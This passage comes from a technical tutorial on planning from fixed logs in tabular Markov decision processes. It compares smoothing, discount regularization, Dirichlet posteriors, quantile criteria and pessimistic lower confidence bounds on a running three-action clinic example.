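The problem is harder when c is small, because the process then passes through the same inaccurate rows many times. For example, a process might succeed with probability 0.01 at each step, fail with probability 0.01 and otherwise stay where it is. Its probability of eventual success is 0.5. An estimated row with 0.005 for success and 0.015 for failure has an L1 error of only 0.01, but the probability of eventual success computed from it is 0.25. Here ℓ = 1 and c = 0.02, so the bound is 0.5 and the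 actual error is 0.25. The chance of leaving plays the same role as 1 − γ in the simulation lemma.

The same approach covers every property expressible in *computation tree logic* at once, such as reaching one set of states while staying inside another, or remaining in a set forever. The learner doesn't have to choose the property before collecting the data. But every relevant row must be accurate, so one state that is rarely visited in the log can prevent the guarantee from holding for the entire chain.

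For this purpose there is a rule for choosing α that limits the distortion from smoothing. If a row has N records and k possible next states, and the most frequent of them occurs m times, the rule is

α = εN² / (10k²m)

Smoothing then changes the row by at most ε/10 in L1 distance. For action 1 and ε = 0.1, α is about 0.42, and it would be about 42 with 10,000 records in the same proportions. α grows with the number of records because the rule allows a fixed amount of distortion, whereas the rules for relative entropy are designed to minimize the total error.

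Estimates of some properties don't need smoothing. Suppose each recorded run begins in a start state and ends either in failure or with a return to that state. The maximum-likelihood chain's failure probability per run then equals the observed share of runs that failed. If 3 runs in 1,000 failed, the estimate is 0.003, and the usual sampling bounds for a proportion apply.

At the other extreme, no estimation method can guarantee a small error for every property in *linear temporal logic*, which describes entire sequences of states. Formulas in this logic can be arbitrarily long, so they can magnify any remaining error. For example, if a process succeeds with probability 0.6 at each step and the table lists 0.601, the true probability of more than 60.05% successes in the first ten million steps is below 0.1%, but the probability computed from the table is above 99.9%.

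## Planning with a smoothed table

With w = αS/(N(s,a) + αS), the weight of the uniform distribution in a smoothed row, the Bellman equation gives a pair the Q-value

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × [(1 − w) × V_rec + w × V_avg]

where V_rec is the average value of the next states in the pair's records, and V_avg is the average over all S possible next states. When records are few, w is close to 1, so the planner values the action almost as if its outcome were random. This lowers the value of an action whose few records turned out well, but it raises the value of one whose records turned out badly. A cautious planner would want only the first effect.

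### Smoothed values in the running example

The two ends are worth 10 and 0, so V_avg is 5. An action without records therefore gets a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for every positive α.

| | True value | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.38 | 5.32 |
| Action 1, poor routine | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.62 | 3.68 |
| Action 2 | 2.7 | 9 | 6.0 | 4.91 |
| Action 3 | 0.45 | undefined | 4.5 | 4.5 |

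With α = 1, the planner still chooses action 2 and loses half the attainable value, just as it did without smoothing. Action 1 has the higher value only if

(60 + α)/(100 + 2α) > (1 + α)/(1 + 2α)

which simplifies to 19α > 40, or α above about 2.1. At that point, smoothing adds more than four invented records to the single real one.

In the poor-routine variant, no smoothing constant α is large enough to rank action 1 above action 2 or action 3. For every α, the smoothed success probability is below 1/2 for action 1, above 1/2 for action 2, and exactly 1/2 for action 3, which was never tried. With α = 5, the planner estimates a value of 3.68 for action 1 and 4.5 for action 3, although their true values are 3.6 and 0.45.

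In this log, the planner avoids action 3 only because the one trial of action 2 succeeded. That trial would fail in seven logs out of ten, which would put the estimate for action 2 below 1/2 and lead the planner to choose action 3. On average over many such logs, the planner would obtain 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 2.7, or about 1.1, while always taking action 1 gives 3.6. With the maximum-likelihood table and a row of zeros for action 3, the average would be about 3.3, because the planner would choose action 1 after a failed trial. The mistake comes from the uniform row that smoothing gives action 3, and unsmoothed counts with a uniform placeholder would cause it too.

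Smoothing can favour or discourage rarely tried actions, depending on how good the average state is. In a maze where only one state has any reward, a random next state is worth little, so smoothing makes untried actions unattractive. If most states are good and a few are disastrous, smoothing makes untried actions look nearly safe.

### Lowering the discount factor is also smoothing

Practitioners with sparse data often plan with a discount factor γ_p below the true γ, then evaluate the resulting policy with the true γ. This is called *discount regularization*. In *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (2024), Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues report that it is common in mobile health, medicine and education. They prove that it produces the same policy as a particular kind of smoothing, though people usually think of it as ignoring delayed effects.

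Take any distribution v over next states and mix it into every row with the same weight w:

P̃(s'|s,a) = (1 − w) P̂(s'|s,a) + w v(s')

The theorem states that the optimal policy for the mixed table with discount γ is also optimal for the original table with discount (1 − w)γ. To prove it, put the mixed row into the Bellman equation for the optimal Q-values:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1 − w)γ Σ_s' P̂(s'|s,a) max_a' Q(s',a') + c

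c = wγ Σ_s' v(s') max_a' Q(s',a')

The term c is the same for every state-action pair because v doesn't depend on s or a. This is therefore the Bellman equation for the original table with discount (1 − w)γ and c added to every reward. Adding c raises every Q-value by c/(1 − (1 − w)γ), so it doesn't change the ranking of actions in any state.

We can check this on the running example with γ = 0.9 and w = 1/9, so that (1 − w)γ = 0.8, and with v split evenly between the two ends. Mixing v into every row, including those of the ends, makes the good end worth 7.5 and the bad end 2.5. If the original rows are the maximum-likelihood ones, actions 1 and 2 are then worth 4.9 and 6.5. Planning on the original rows with a discount of 0.8 gives 2.4 and 4.0, each exactly 2.5 lower.

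The planner chooses action 2 either way, and would do so for any mixing weight below 1. Mixing both rows with the same weight moves their success probabilities the same fraction of the way towards a common point, so the larger one stays larger. Add-α smoothing could reverse the order only because it gives the two rows different weights.

The theorem holds for any v, so mixing every row with a move to the best state with probability 1 leads to the same policy as mixing every row with a move to the worst state with probability 1. Lowering the discount factor corresponds to mixing in a row of zeros, as if the process stopped with probability w at each step.

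This helps to interpret a result in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which describes a lower discount factor as a form of pessimism because the resulting values equal the pessimistic values over a set of models. Suppose, for example, that a share w of the probability in every row could go to any state. In the worst case, it all goes to the least valuable state, which is the same for every row, so the theorem applies. The values are pessimistic, but the redirected share is the same whether a row has one record or a hundred.

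### When a shorter horizon helps

There is good evidence that a lower discount factor can improve plans when data are scarce. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) attribute this benefit to less overfitting in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. When the planning discount factor γ_p is 0, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in the transition table can't affect its choice. As γ_p rises, more policies become optimal for some possible table, so chance patterns in the data can affect the choice in more ways.

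Jiang and colleagues prove that, for known rewards, this set of policies never shrinks as γ_p increases. Suppose a policy is optimal for some table at a low discount factor. Adding the right probability of staying in the same state slows the process down, so that at a higher discount factor every policy's value is a fixed multiple of its old value and the same policy is still optimal. The set contains one policy at γ_p = 0 if no state has tied rewards, and at least A^(S−2) policies near γ_p = 1 unless every state offers the same maximum reward. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

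Their bound on the loss is easiest to read in terms of horizons. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) and H_p = 1/(1 − γ_p), let every pair have n independent records, and let |Π| be the number of policies in the set at γ_p. With probability 1 − δ,

loss ≤ (H − H_p) + 2H_p² × √(ln(2SA|Π|/δ) / (2n))

The first term bounds the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and the second bounds the loss from errors in the table. With γ = 0.9, 10 states, 2 actions, δ = 0.05 and |Π| at its maximum of 1,024, the bound is smallest at γ_p = 0.67 for n = 1,000 and at γ_p = 0.90 for n = 10,000. Its values there are 8.5 and 5.2 respectively, while no policy can lose more than 10. The bound is far too loose for choosing γ_p in practice, but it correctly predicts that more data favours a longer horizon.

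Jiang and colleagues tested this prediction on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The logs had between 5 and 50 trajectories of ten steps, or an average of 2.5 to 25 records per state-action pair. The best planning discount factor γ_p rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65, far below 0.99. They also chose γ_p by cross-validation, fitting one table to two thirds of the records and evaluating the resulting policy on a table fitted to the rest. Cross-validation came close to the best fixed γ_p at every log size, even though values computed from a small validation table are biased.

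### Uneven records

The bound assumes equal counts for all pairs. In that case, add-α smoothing has the same weight in every row and leads to the same policy as some lower discount factor. Rathnam and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where the two methods had identical losses at every weight.

With unequal counts, the methods differ. To find the smoothing that corresponds to a discount factor γ_p, set the two weights equal:

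αS / (N(s,a) + αS) = (γ − γ_p)/γ

Solving for the total pseudo-count gives

αS = ((γ − γ_p)/γ_p) × N(s,a)

The implied pseudo-count is therefore proportional to the number of real records. For γ = 0.9 and γ_p = 0.8, the factor is 0.125.

| | Records | Added counts, α = 1 | Weight, α = 1 | Added counts, γ_p = 0.8 | Weight, γ_p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 12.5 | 11% |
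| Action 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% | 0.125 | 11% |
| Action 3 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 0 | 11% |

Laplace's rule adds two counts to every row. Lowering the discount factor instead replaces one ninth of each row, which amounts to adding a hundred times as many counts to action 1 as to action 2. Action 1's row is already accurate, yet it loses the same fraction as action 2's row, which rests on one lucky trial. For action 3, eight ninths of the row is still whatever placeholder the software uses. Collecting more data doesn't reduce the one-ninth weight unless somebody also raises γ_p.

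Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in *temporal-difference learning*. This method estimates a policy's values without a transition table, by repeatedly moving each state's value towards the reward plus the discounted value of a recorded next state. Lowering the discount factor has the same effect as adding a penalty on squared values, plus some rescaling. The penalty is averaged over the records, so it is weak for states with few records and absent for unvisited states.

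In experiments on a 4 × 4 grid with 400 records, discount regularization helped most when the records were spread almost evenly over the states. But an ordinary penalty on squared values, which treats all states alike, also helped less when the records were uneven. So the fact that discount regularization penalizes some states more than others can't fully explain why it helped less with uneven records.

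The evidence on transition tables was also unclear at first. In *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021) proved the equivalence for a uniform v and predicted that add-α smoothing would do better on uneven logs. They tested this prediction in three small environments and called the result inconclusive. In one environment, where the agent chooses between a small and a large reward at opposite ends of a line, no form of smoothing helped once enough of the logged actions came from the optimal policy.

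### A separate weight for each row

Rathnam and colleagues' later work gives each pair its own weight, chosen to minimise the mean squared error of its row. With N records, mixing in the uniform row with weight w gives an expected squared error of

(1 − w)² × Σ_s' P(s'|s,a)(1 − P(s'|s,a))/N + w² × Σ_s' (1/S − P(s'|s,a))²

The first term is sampling noise, which smoothing reduces. The second is the squared bias that smoothing introduces. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

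w* = K/(K + N), where K = Σ_s' P(s'|s,a)(1 − P(s'|s,a)) / Σ_s' (1/S − P(s'|s,a))²

K acts as a total pseudo-count, so this is add-α smoothing with a separate constant α = K/S for each row. The constant is large when the true row is nearly uniform and zero when the row is deterministic.

With the true probabilities of the running example, K is 24 for action 1 and 5.25 for action 2. The weights are 0.19 and 0.84, and the values are 5.226 and 5.220, so action 1 is better by less than 0.01. In the poor-routine variant, the value of action 1 is 3.77, so the planner chooses action 2 again and ranks even the untried action 3 above action 1. This happens even though the formula uses the true probabilities, which no learner would have.

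A learner has to estimate K. The obvious method, putting the observed frequencies into the formula, doesn't smooth a row with one record, because such a row looks deterministic and so gets a K and a weight of zero. In the example, action 2 therefore stays at 9 even though its row is unreliable, while the well-recorded row for action 1 gets a weight of 19% and action 1 drops to 5.23.

The problem can also affect rows with more than one record, since the weight is zero whenever all the records show the same outcome. If action 2 had five records, this would happen in about 17% of logs.

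Rathnam and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may be too poor to set the weight when data are scarce, and they mention the observed frequencies as one option. Their published results use another method, which *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) describes in an appendix. They draw many possible rows from a Dirichlet posterior, a distribution over rows that combines the observed counts with prior pseudo-counts, and choose the weight with the lowest average squared error across those rows.

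This avoids the zero weight, because most of the drawn rows aren't deterministic. With one prior pseudo-count for each end, the weight is 2/3 for action 2 and 0.17 for action 1. The values are then 6.0 and 5.25, so the planner still chooses action 2. The result also depends on the prior, since very small pseudo-counts would produce nearly deterministic rows and bring back weights close to zero.

Rathnam and colleagues compared the methods on three small environments, averaging the results across 5,000 logs. The *random chain* is the kind of 10-state problem that Jiang and colleagues used. *River Swim* has six states in a row, where swimming left always works and leads to a small reward, while swimming right against the current often fails but leads to a larger one. *GridWorld* is a random 4 × 4 grid with one high-reward cell. The table gives the approximate range of average losses across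 all methods and all weights from no smoothing to complete smoothing.

| Environment | Range of losses | Add-α compared with a lower discount |
|---|---|---|
| Random chain | 2.4 to 2.85 | Lower loss |
| River Swim | 6 to 30 | Lower loss |
| GridWorld | 36.6 to 38.4 | Similar loss |

Without tuning, the row-specific weights matched or came close to the best single α in all three environments. The choice of method mattered a great deal in River Swim, but in GridWorld the worst setting was only about 5% worse than the best. In a cancer-treatment simulator with 256 states, add-α smoothing and a lower discount factor performed about equally well. The row-specific weights again came close to the lowest loss, which is useful because a badly chosen global setting could raise the loss from about 240 to 300.

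In the three small environments, the starting state and action of each record were drawn uniformly at random. Rows therefore had few records only by chance, and none was like the rows for action 3, which the logging policy never takes. The results support row-specific smoothing for mildly uneven logs, but they provide little evidence about logs with narrow coverage.

Knowledge of the environment made a larger difference than the choice of weight. In River Swim, Rathnam and colleagues replaced the uniform distribution with a simple guess that one action always moves left and the other always moves right. The resulting loss was lower than that of the methods that mix the same distribution into every row.

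### Accuracy and caution

Rathnam and colleagues state that a table with a low squared error doesn't guarantee a good policy. In River Swim, where the best policy is to swim right, a table that greatly overestimates the chance of success still produces the correct choice, while a smaller underestimate can lead the planner to choose the small reward on the left. In their 2021 experiments, a lower loss did not consistently accompany a lower squared error.

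They also tried choosing each weight to minimise the error in the pair's Q-value, which seems more relevant to planning, but this performed worse than using a single weight for all pairs. If all the estimated Q-values are too high, for example, this rule gives the average full weight for every pair above it and no weight for every pair below it. That reduces each error separately, but a good decision depends on the differences between the actions' Q-values.

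The method is also not pessimistic, which Rathnam and colleagues explain by comparing it with algorithms that subtract a penalty for uncertainty. Smoothing changes a Q-value by γw times the difference between the average value and the value estimated from the records. This is a penalty for state-action pairs above the average and a bonus for pairs below it, so guarantees for pessimistic algorithms don't apply. Rathnam and colleagues give no performance guarantee of their own.

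The bonus comes from the distribution that smoothing mixes in. That distribution has no effect on the policy when it has the same weight in every row, but it matters a great deal when it has more weight in rows with few records. If Laplace's two extra counts in each row of the running example go to a worthless absorbing state instead of being split between the two ends, the three actions are worth 5.29, 3 and 0. Action 1 is worth 3.53 in the poor-routine variant, so the planner chooses correctly in both cases.

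## Bayesian posteriors over transition tables

Adding pseudo-counts to a row is a way to state which rows seem plausible before looking at the log. A *prior* expresses this explicitly as a probability distribution over rows, and Bayes' rule combines it with the counts to give a *posterior*. A smoothed table contains only the posterior's average. The full distribution also measures how uncertain each row is, so a planner can treat one lucky success differently from sixty successes in a hundred trials. It can't replace missing records, so the posterior for an empty row depends entirely on the prior.

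### The Dirichlet update

A *Dirichlet distribution* over a row has one positive parameter α_s' for each possible next state s', and its density is proportional to

Π_s' P(s'|s,a)^(α_s' − 1)

If every parameter is 1, all possible rows have the same density, which gives the *uniform prior*. With only two next states, the distribution is a Beta distribution.

The likelihood of the row's records is Π_s' P(s'|s,a)^N(s,a,s'). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by this likelihood, so the exponents add up:

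Π_s' P(s'|s,a)^(α_s' + N(s,a,s') − 1)

This is again a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters α_s' + N(s,a,s'). Each record simply adds 1 to one parameter. If α₀ is the sum of the prior parameters, the posterior mean and variance of an entry are

m(s') = (N(s,a,s') + α_s') / (N(s,a) + α₀)

Var(s') = m(s') × (1 − m(s')) / (N(s,a) + α₀ + 1)

When all prior parameters equal α, the posterior mean equals the add-α smoothed estimate. Planning on the posterior mean therefore leads to the same mistakes as planning with a smoothed table. Planning on the mean also ignores the variance, which differs greatly between the rows of the running example. Under a uniform prior, the success probability has a posterior standard deviation of 0.05 for action 1, 0.24 for action 2 and 0.29 for action 3. The usual large-sample formula gave a standard error of zero for action 2.

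The *mode* of the posterior, its point of highest density, is a different estimate. If every posterior parameter is at least 1 and their sum exceeds S, the mode is

(N(s,a,s') + α_s' − 1) / (N(s,a) + α₀ − S)

Under a uniform prior, the posterior mode is N(s,a,s')/N(s,a), the maximum-likelihood row. For action 2, the posterior density is 2p, which is highest at p = 1, although half of the probability lies below 0.71. For action 3, the density is flat, so no row is more probable than another. Laplace's rule gives the posterior mean under a uniform prior and also the posterior mode under a Dirichlet prior with all parameters equal to 2. The term "Bayesian estimate" therefore identifies a specific table only if the prior and the choice of mean or mode are also given.

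If the prior treats rows as independent, each row's posterior depends only on that row's own records. A row with no records has a likelihood of 1 whatever its entries are, so its posterior equals its prior. If action 3 is never taken, the posteriors for its rows equal their priors whether the log holds 101 decisions or 100 million. Large-sample theory usually excludes this problem by assumption. For example, the asymptotic results in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) assume that every state-action pair appears infinitely often as the log grows.

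### Planning on the mean or on one sampled table

For a single decision, the value computed from the posterior mean table equals the average value over the posterior. In longer tasks, it generally doesn't. In the earlier example of a process that collects a reward of 1 per step until it leaves a state for good, suppose that the probability p of staying is unknown, so the state is worth 1/(1 − 0.9p). Under a uniform prior and no records, the mean table has p = 0.5 and gives a value of 1.82, but the average of the values over all p is 2.56. The two differ because p is the same on every visit, while using the mean table is equivalent to drawing a new p each time.

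Another method draws one complete table from the posterior and plans as if it were true. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, traces the method to Strens (2000) and relates it to Thompson sampling, an older method for repeated choices between actions. In the running example with a uniform prior, action 1 is best in 22% of the sampled tables, action 2 in 52% and action 3 in 26%. The action chosen this way has an average value of about 2.7, half that of action 1.

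This randomness helps an online learner explore, but a planner working from a fixed log loses the same value without learning anything.

Sampling can still be part of a useful offline method if something else restrains the policy. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (May 2026), Lin, Zhang and colleagues train ten neural networks on a log to predict the next state, then sample among them. The experiments aren't tabular, although the convergence proofs assume finitely many states and actions. On 18 logs from simulated robots, the method averaged 91.2 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert, compared with 88.2 for the strongest competing method.

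This method's posterior is a set of network weights proportional to exp(−βF), not a Dirichlet distribution. Here β is a constant and F is the average squared difference between the current Q-values and the values implied by the network's predictions. A high weight reflects agreement with the current value estimates, not new evidence about where an action leads. On one family of tasks, the weights were so uneven that the ten networks were equivalent to between 1.3 and 2 equally weighted ones. The main objective draws a new model at every step. For fixed weights, this gives the same values as planning on the weighted average of the models, because a Bellman average is linear in each row of transition probabilities.

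Lin and colleagues call their method free of pessimism because it subtracts no penalty for uncertainty. But it penalises policies that move far from a reference policy, which they describe as the one that produced the log. Without this penalty, scores fell by 5% to 79%. The models' predicted returns also remained above the actual returns. So the results are good evidence for sampling combined with a restriction on the policy, but not for sampling alone.

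### Maximising a low quantile

A more cautious planner can ask what value a policy would reach in nearly all plausible tables. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, developed this approach. For a level q such as 5%, it looks for the policy with the largest y that satisfies

Pr( V^π(s₀) ≥ y | log ) ≥ 1 − q

The probability is taken over the posterior on transition tables. V^π already averages over the random outcomes within each table, so the criterion protects against uncertainty about the table but not against unlucky outcomes when the table is known.

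In the running example, the posterior probability that p lies below x for action 2 is x², so the 5% quantile is √0.05 ≈ 0.224 and the corresponding value is 9√0.05 ≈ 2.01. For action 3, the 5% quantile is 0.05, which happens to equal its true success probability.

| | True value | Value at posterior mean | 5% quantile of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 5.4 | 5.38 | 4.66 |
| Action 1, poor routine | 3.6 | 3.62 | 2.91 |
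| Action 2 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 2.01 |
| Action 3 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The quantile rule chooses action 1 in both variants, while the posterior mean favours action 2. Action 2 would need four successes in four trials to overtake action 1 in the original problem. With a true success rate of 0.3, that happens less than 1% of the time.

The choice of action depends on the level q. Action 1 scores higher when q is below about 33% in the original problem, but only when q is below about 12% in the poor-routine variant. At q = 20% in that variant, action 2 would score 4.0 and action 1 would score 3.3.

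*Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes the quantile criterion for ignoring both the average performance and the outcomes below the quantile. Suppose one policy is worth 5 with posterior probability 96% and 0 otherwise, and another is certain to be worth 4.9. At the 5% level, the first policy ranks higher with a score of 5, although its average is only 4.8 and it has a 4% chance of being worth 0.

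For tasks with many steps, finding the best policy under this criterion is NP-hard in general, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Quantiles aren't additive across steps, so the quantile of a policy's total value satisfies no Bellman equation. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) develops a common approximation, which builds a set of tables with high posterior probability and plans for the worst table in the set.

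Lobo and colleagues show that such sets can be far too conservative. In their example, a row has three next states and a Dirichlet posterior with parameters 10, 10 and 1. Moving to either of the first two states gives a reward of 0.25, and moving to the third gives −1. The set of rows within an L1 distance of 0.277 from the posterior mean has 80% posterior probability, and the worst row in it has an expected reward of 0.025. The 20% posterior quantile of the expected reward is about 0.15, although they calculate 0.17. The set is too large for this purpose because it also has to cover errors that move probability between the first two states, which don't affect the expected reward.

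They therefore apply the quantile directly inside the Bellman equation. For each state-action pair, the planner takes the q-quantile of the immediate reward plus the discounted next-state value, then chooses the action with the highest result. Repeating this converges, as ordinary value iteration does. The method is offline and tabular, and it can run using only rows sampled from the posterior.

The level needs adjusting, because a quantile at every step doesn't have the same meaning as a quantile of the total. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, prove that with independent rows the stepwise value is a valid lower bound on the q-quantile of the total if each step uses the level

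1 − (1 − q)^(1/S)

For q = 5% and 100 states, this level is about 0.05%. A planner that uses it will be very cautious about any row with few records.

Song and colleagues' May 2026 paper is mainly about online learning in tabular problems. Their algorithm starts with low quantiles and later raises them for pairs with few visits, because a quantile above one half works as a bonus for uncertainty. With a fixed log, only the low quantiles are useful.

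For a row with N records, they show that the stepwise quantile changes the average next-state value by approximately

z_q × √(variance of the next state's value / N)

where z_q is the quantile of a standard normal distribution, or −1.645 at 5%. After discounting, this lowers the value of action 1 by about 0.73, which agrees well with the table. For action 2, it gives a reduction of 6.8 from a true value of 2.7, so the result would be negative in a problem without negative rewards. The approximation needs many more records than one, whereas the exact posterior quantile works for any number.

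### Planning with beliefs that change during deployment

The methods so far hold the posterior fixed while the policy runs. If the policy can respond to new outcomes, the posterior can change with each transition, and a plan can take this into account in advance. Duff's *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, which the survey presents in detail, does this by making the Dirichlet parameters part of the state. If φ stands for all of these parameters, the Bellman equation becomes

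V(s,φ) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' m_φ(s'|s,a) V(s',φ') ]

Here m_φ is the posterior mean row, and φ' is φ with 1 added to the parameter for the transition just observed. An action now provides both a reward and information for later choices.

This makes no difference in the running example, because the process never returns to the decision state. The planner chooses action 2, as it does with the posterior mean. Suppose instead that the clinic treats several patients in turn and wants as many good ends as possible. Let action 1 succeed exactly 60% of the time, let action 2 be unavailable, and give action 3 a uniform prior. With three patients, starting with action 3 gives 1.78 expected successes under the prior, slightly fewer than the 1.80 from always using action 1. With four patients, starting with action 3 gives 2.43 compared with 2.40, so trying the unknown treatment is worthwhile.

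Since action 3's true success rate is only 5%, the trial would reduce the number of good ends by about 0.58 on average. The planner would usually return to action 1 after the first patient. A planner that can't learn during deployment couldn't switch back, so the same prior can justify trying an action when the planner can learn and avoiding it when it can't. Bayes-adaptive planning therefore solves a different problem from planning with only a fixed log, because the log supplies the starting beliefs and the deployed policy collects the missing data.

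Exact solutions are rarely possible. According to the survey, a planner with S states may have to consider S^t combinations of states and beliefs over t steps, which is a million for ten states and six steps. Practical methods search only some of these combinations, sample transition tables, or keep the beliefs fixed and add a bonus for uncertainty.

*EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, December 2025) uses a form of the last approach. The algorithm plans on the posterior mean but replaces part of each reward with a measure of uncertainty, and it replaces more when uncertainty is higher. It is an online method, and both its theory and its experiments are tabular. In a small test problem with two loops of states, it collected an average reward of 395 in 1,000 steps, compared with 233 for planning on the mean alone. A planner with a fixed log would need to penalize uncertainty instead of rewarding it.

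### What the prior puts into rare and empty rows

Ma and Lee also give an exact formula for how much of a row's error comes from the data and how much from the prior. Let P̂ be the observed frequencies, P₀ the prior mean and P the true row. The error of the posterior mean is then

N/(N + α₀) × (P̂ − P) + α₀/(N + α₀) × (P₀ − P)

The table applies this formula to the success probabilities in the running example, with a uniform prior (α₀ = 2, P₀ = 0.5).

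| | Error from data | Error from prior | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Action 2 | 0.233 | 0.133 | 0.367 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Ma and Lee's guarantees rely on exploration, which increases N wherever it matters, so the error from the prior fades. In a fixed log, N stays at zero for action 3, so the data get no weight in the estimate for that action.

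An informative prior can help. Suppose the clinic knows that new treatments of this kind succeed about one time in five, and expresses this with pseudo-counts of 1 for success and 4 for failure. The posterior means then give values of 5.23, 3.0 and 1.8, so even a planner that uses only the mean chooses action 1. It also chooses action 1 in the poor-routine variant, where that action is worth 3.51. This benefit comes from knowledge about other treatments, so it depends on how reliable that knowledge is.

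Quantile planning also depends on the prior, and in an empty row both the prior's mean and its strength matter. The next table shows this for action 3 with equal pseudo-counts for the two ends.

| Pseudo-count for each end | Mean value | 5% quantile of value |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4.5 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.26 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 3.76 |

With 50 pseudo-counts for each end in every row, the quantile rule ranks both rarely tried actions above action 1 in the poor-routine variant, because it counts the invented records as real evidence.

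A uniform prior can cause the same problem unintentionally. Suppose each end consists of 500 separate states of equal value. A uniform prior over the 1,000 next states has 1,000 pseudo-counts, which makes it almost certain that about half of the probability goes to good states. The 5% quantile for action 3 rises from 0.45 to about 4.27 with no new data on the action. Keeping the total pseudo-count at 2, with 0.002 for each state, brings the quantile back to 0.45. Anyone using a planner that relies on low quantiles in a large table should therefore check what the prior implies about values, as well as whether it looks neutral about individual states.

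When rows are independent, records of some state-action pairs don't inform the estimates for unrecorded pairs. A hierarchical or structured prior lets them do so by assuming that rows resemble each other. The simplest form is parameter tying, where the designer groups state-action pairs and each group shares one row. According to the survey, tying reduces the number of records needed but usually requires somebody to define the groups by hand. Other methods learn the groups from the data. Ma and Lee used a single Dirichlet distribution for all states in a navigation task where moves worked similarly everywhere, and their algorithm then needed fewer steps to solve the task.

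The assumption can also be badly wrong. If the clinic assumes that all three treatments have the same success probability, the 61 successes in 101 trials give an estimate of 0.60 for each. The 5% quantile for action 3 is then about 4.7, more than ten times the action's true value. The clinic can't detect this error from the log, because no patient has ever received action 3.

When records exist, they can sometimes reveal a poor prior. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) gives each transition an interval of prior probabilities and a range for how many records that interval is worth. The interval can widen again if new data contradict it. The method continues to sample the environment, so it can respond to such conflicts. However, more data don't always correct a prior when the learner chooses which data to collect. Ma and Lee prove that,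 with a confident but wrong prior, their algorithm can repeatedly choose the worse of two actions.

The logging policy's choices may also carry information about the transition table, which the standard Dirichlet update ignores. For example, if doctors avoid action 3 because they have seen it fail elsewhere, its absence from the log is evidence against it. Using this evidence would require a model of what the doctors knew.

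### Averages over the prior and guarantees for every table

A 95% *credible* bound is correct with posterior probability 95%, given the prior and the log. If the true tables were drawn from the prior, such bounds would be correct in 95% of cases. The optimizer's curse would also disappear on average. For example, among many treatments with uniformly distributed success rates, those that succeeded in their only trial would have an average rate of 2/3, which equals the entry for action 2. Choosing the policy after seeing the log would not change either result, because the posterior already conditions on the log.

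For a particular transition table, a lower bound set at the 5% posterior quantile can be too high much more than 5% of the time. With a uniform prior and one trial of an action, the 5% quantile of its success probability is 0.224 after a success and 0.025 after a failure. If the true probability is 0.2, the bound is too high whenever the trial succeeds, which happens 20% of the time. If the true probability is 0.02, the bound is too high in every log. Averaged uniformly over true probabilities from 0 to 1, the error rate is exactly 5%.

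Repetition doesn't help with an empty row. The lower bound for an untried action is always 0.05, so it is correct in every log if the true probability is at least 0.05 and wrong in every log otherwise. A guarantee for every possible table can't rely on an average of this kind. For an action with no records, no prior restrictions and no negative rewards, the highest lower bound that is always valid is zero.

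## Lower confidence bounds and worst-case models

Giving an empty row a value of zero keeps a planner from choosing an action nobody has tried. For rows with some records, a learner can compute a *lower confidence bound*, a number that lies below the true value in all but a small share of logs, whatever the true table is. A pessimistic planner picks the policy with the highest such bound. It can compute the bound by subtracting a penalty from the estimated value, or by finding the value under the worst table that still fits the log.

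### Subtracting a penalty

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple penalty. A lower bound only has to guard against overestimates, so a one-sided version is enough:

b(s,a) = γ × (range of next-state values) × √(ln(1/δ) / (2N(s,a)))

In the running example with δ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.97 for action 1, which has 100 records, and 9.66 for action 2, which has one. Subtracting the penalty leaves lower bounds of 4.43 for action 1 and −0.66 for action 2. Since no reward is negative, the planner can raise the bound for action 2 to 0. Action 3 has no records, so its bound is also 0. The planner therefore chooses action 1. It also does so in the poor-routine variant, where the bound for action 1 is 2.63. To overtake action 1 in the original problem, action 2 would need five successes in five trials, which has a probability of about 0.2%.

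In a larger table, δ has to cover every row where an error could lead to a worse plan. Dividing δ equally among 1,000 state-action pairs replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(1,000/δ), which doubles the penalty at δ = 0.1.

If all the lower bounds hold, the planner never overestimates the value of the policy it chooses. Of the two errors that bound the loss from plug-in planning, only the underestimate of the optimal policy's value remains. In the example, the penalised planner estimates this value as 4.43 when it is actually 5.4, so the loss is at most 0.97. The planner in fact chooses an optimal policy, so the loss is zero. Over many logs like this one, plug-in planning chose policies with an average estimated value of 6.48 but an average true value of 4.59.

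In longer tasks, the penalty enters the Bellman equation at every step. Let V̂ be the penalised values and π̂ the policy that looks best under them. Suppose each row's penalty is at least as large as the error that the row causes in the discounted average of V̂. Then the following holds with the true probabilities on the right:

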